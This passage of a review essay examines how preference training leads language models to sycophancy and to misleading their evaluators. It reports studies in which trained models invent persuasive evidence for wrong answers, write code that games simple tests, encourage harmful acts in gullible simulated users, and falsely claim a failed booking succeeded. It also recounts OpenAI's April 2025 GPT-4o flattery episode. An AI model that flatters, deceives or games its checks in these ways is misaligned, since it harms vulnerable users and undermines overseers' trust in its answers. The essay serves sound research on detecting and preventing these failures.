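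A liking for unwarranted agreement may not be as universal as the experiments suggest. Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that representative pools may better capture people's dislike of unwarranted validation. The comparison cannot establish this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters.

A rater's role may matter as much as their background. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request themselves, and participants in the *Science* experiments judged replies about their own conduct, real or imagined. The Reddit readers who blamed the same kind of person were outsiders. The researchers selected posts with that verdict, so this does not show how often outsiders resist flattery. For personal advice, a developer could try having someone other than the advice-seeker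 rate the answers to see whether the preference for agreement shrinks.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters can approve a wrong answer because it flatters them. They can also approve one because they cannot tell that it is wrong, and training then favours answers whose mistakes are hard to see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with real evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

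The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two preference models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but evaluators approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They also made more mistakes:

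| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialized preference model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preference model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

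Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticised this set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the preference models were never given the story. The policy received only a short opening excerpt, which in about 87% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. Neither model could learn to favour correct answers, so training could reward little besides persuasive writing. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

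They then repeated the experiment with the general preference model, giving both models the full story and using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy score rose, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell. Chandna and colleagues reran only this set-up and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

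Their criticism narrows the finding but does not make it irrelevant. The experiment shows what training can do when the source of reward cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Raters who have a few minutes to judge a long legal analysis may be in much the same position, even if the software gives every model the full text. But the increases in error should not be read as estimates for a well-built training run.

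### Length and format

Early work treated a preference for long answers as a leading example of bias in human ratings. The experiments by Singhal and by Eisenstein suggest that the bias comes more from the preference models, since policies learned to write long answers and lists that raters had preferred only slightly or not at all. Raters in *Diverging Preferences* also often disagreed about length, which would be odd if nearly everyone wanted longer answers.

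Padding still appeared in the 2026 experiments with Qwen3-8B, but adjusting the scores for length, which is easy to measure, removed it. Wen and colleagues class the padding Singhal found as reward hacking that does not mislead people, because a developer can notice it by reading a few answers. Flattery and plausible mistakes are harder to correct because the developer may fall for them too.

### Users singled out

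Even a rare weakness among raters can do damage if the policy can detect which raters have it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. The other users preferred sensible advice.

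Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage the harmful behaviour with them and to behave properly with everyone else. It did not need to be told outright that these users were gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

This kind of harm barely shows up in averages. If the policy moves 5 nats from the reference model for 2% of users and not at all for others, the average KL distance is only 0.1 nats. Average approval goes up because the harmed users give good ratings.

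Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained on unfiltered data, and filtering led it to learn to talk users out of the trip instead.

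Language models simulated all the users, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that real users respond in the same proportions. They also point out that it is harder for the policy to single out paid raters, because it normally knows nothing about the person judging its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters generally share. This protection disappears when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant, or when the ratings come from users. A developer who trains on such ratings should examine conversations from the training data, separately for different kinds of users, instead of relying on general benchmarks.

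### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already encountered a version of this problem in a product. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

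The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In the shorter post, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

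Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations were generally positive, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

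Over the weekend after the release, OpenAI monitored early use and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative;
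- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback.

The episode fits the pattern in the research well. The user trial measured approval, and a model that flatters people will do well on such a test. The episode is weaker evidence about varied raters and KL penalties, because OpenAI does not mention a KL penalty in either post, identify the primary reward signal, or describe the people whose judgments lay behind it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say which of them gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The episode shows that ratings drawn from a very large user base did not prevent sycophancy, but not that a varied pool of raters or a well-chosen penalty failed to prevent it.

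### Which shared preferences are mistakes

A preference can be nearly universal without being an error. People may reasonably want a chatbot to be kind, and a company that trained kindness out of its model to improve accuracy would serve its users worse. OpenAI describes usefulness and supportiveness as desirable qualities that can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needs correcting, and they treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate kind of mistake. A test that penalized all agreement would favour models that dispute correct claims.

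Warmth and endorsement can have separate effects on the reader. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the reply. Whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A reply can therefore be friendly and still tell someone to apologize, and making a flattering model sound colder would not undo the harm.

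Separating them in training seems to be harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose these values as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the values. The effect is small, but it arose without any human raters, so people's taste for flattery is not its only source.

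Letting users choose a personality does not solve the problem either. It accommodates differences in taste, and OpenAI promised more such choice after the GPT-4o episode. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Evidence beyond first impressions

Correcting a shared error takes information that raters' immediate opinions do not contain. Where an answer can be checked, the simplest source of that information is the result of the check. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Extra information also helped in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, where a preference model given the story rewarded accuracy much better than one without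 it.

Models can learn to exploit a partial check. The programs trained to pass the two simplest tests learned to pass simple tests, including ones evaluators wrote later, without becoming more correct. Many questions also have no answer to check. For example, whether someone should apologize to a sister is a matter of judgment, although a developer can check any factual claims in the advice.

For such questions, a developer can at least rebalance the comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting them by whether the user's claim was valid, then reweighting them so that agreement does not win too often where the user needed correcting. They did not train a model to test this. In an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, balancing a dataset by length barely weakened the preference model's length bias, so reweighting may not help much either.

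More capable raters notice more mistakes. The GPT-4o testers vaguely sensed a problem that the automated evaluations had missed. But expertise has limits, since the trained programs misled evaluators who were experienced programmers and could run tests.

Raters can also get help from other models, which might break a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticize an answer or debate each other. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. They also tested a probe designed to detect signs of a wrong answer in a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

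*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate where AI models supply the feedback, which is a different problem from helping a person judge. An AI that helps raters can also add its own bias. Raters who rely on a critic trained to be supportive may approve more flattery than they would without it, so developers should test raters with and without help on answers with known errors.

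People often rate an answer before they find out how well it worked. The simulated user who gave a thumbs-up for a false booking would presumably have rated it differently after discovering the problem at the airport. Asking for ratings later would let people use that information without needing any expertise. It would also catch some bad advice that feels good at the time, such as encouragement to send an angry message.

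Waiting for the outcome before asking users to rate advice is slow, many users will not reply, and a bad outcome may have nothing to do with the advice. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which avoids the wait by simulating what happens after the advice is given. Errors in the simulation then carry into the ratings, and a policy could learn to exploit them just as it exploits errors in a preference model.

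A developer also has to choose the later measure carefully. Measuring long-term satisfaction by how often people return may reward flattery again, because participants in the *Science* experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. They reported this right after the conversation, so the result does not show whether they would still feel that way after losing a friend. In a follow-up survey, the developer would do better to ask what the person did and how it turned out before asking whether they liked the advice.
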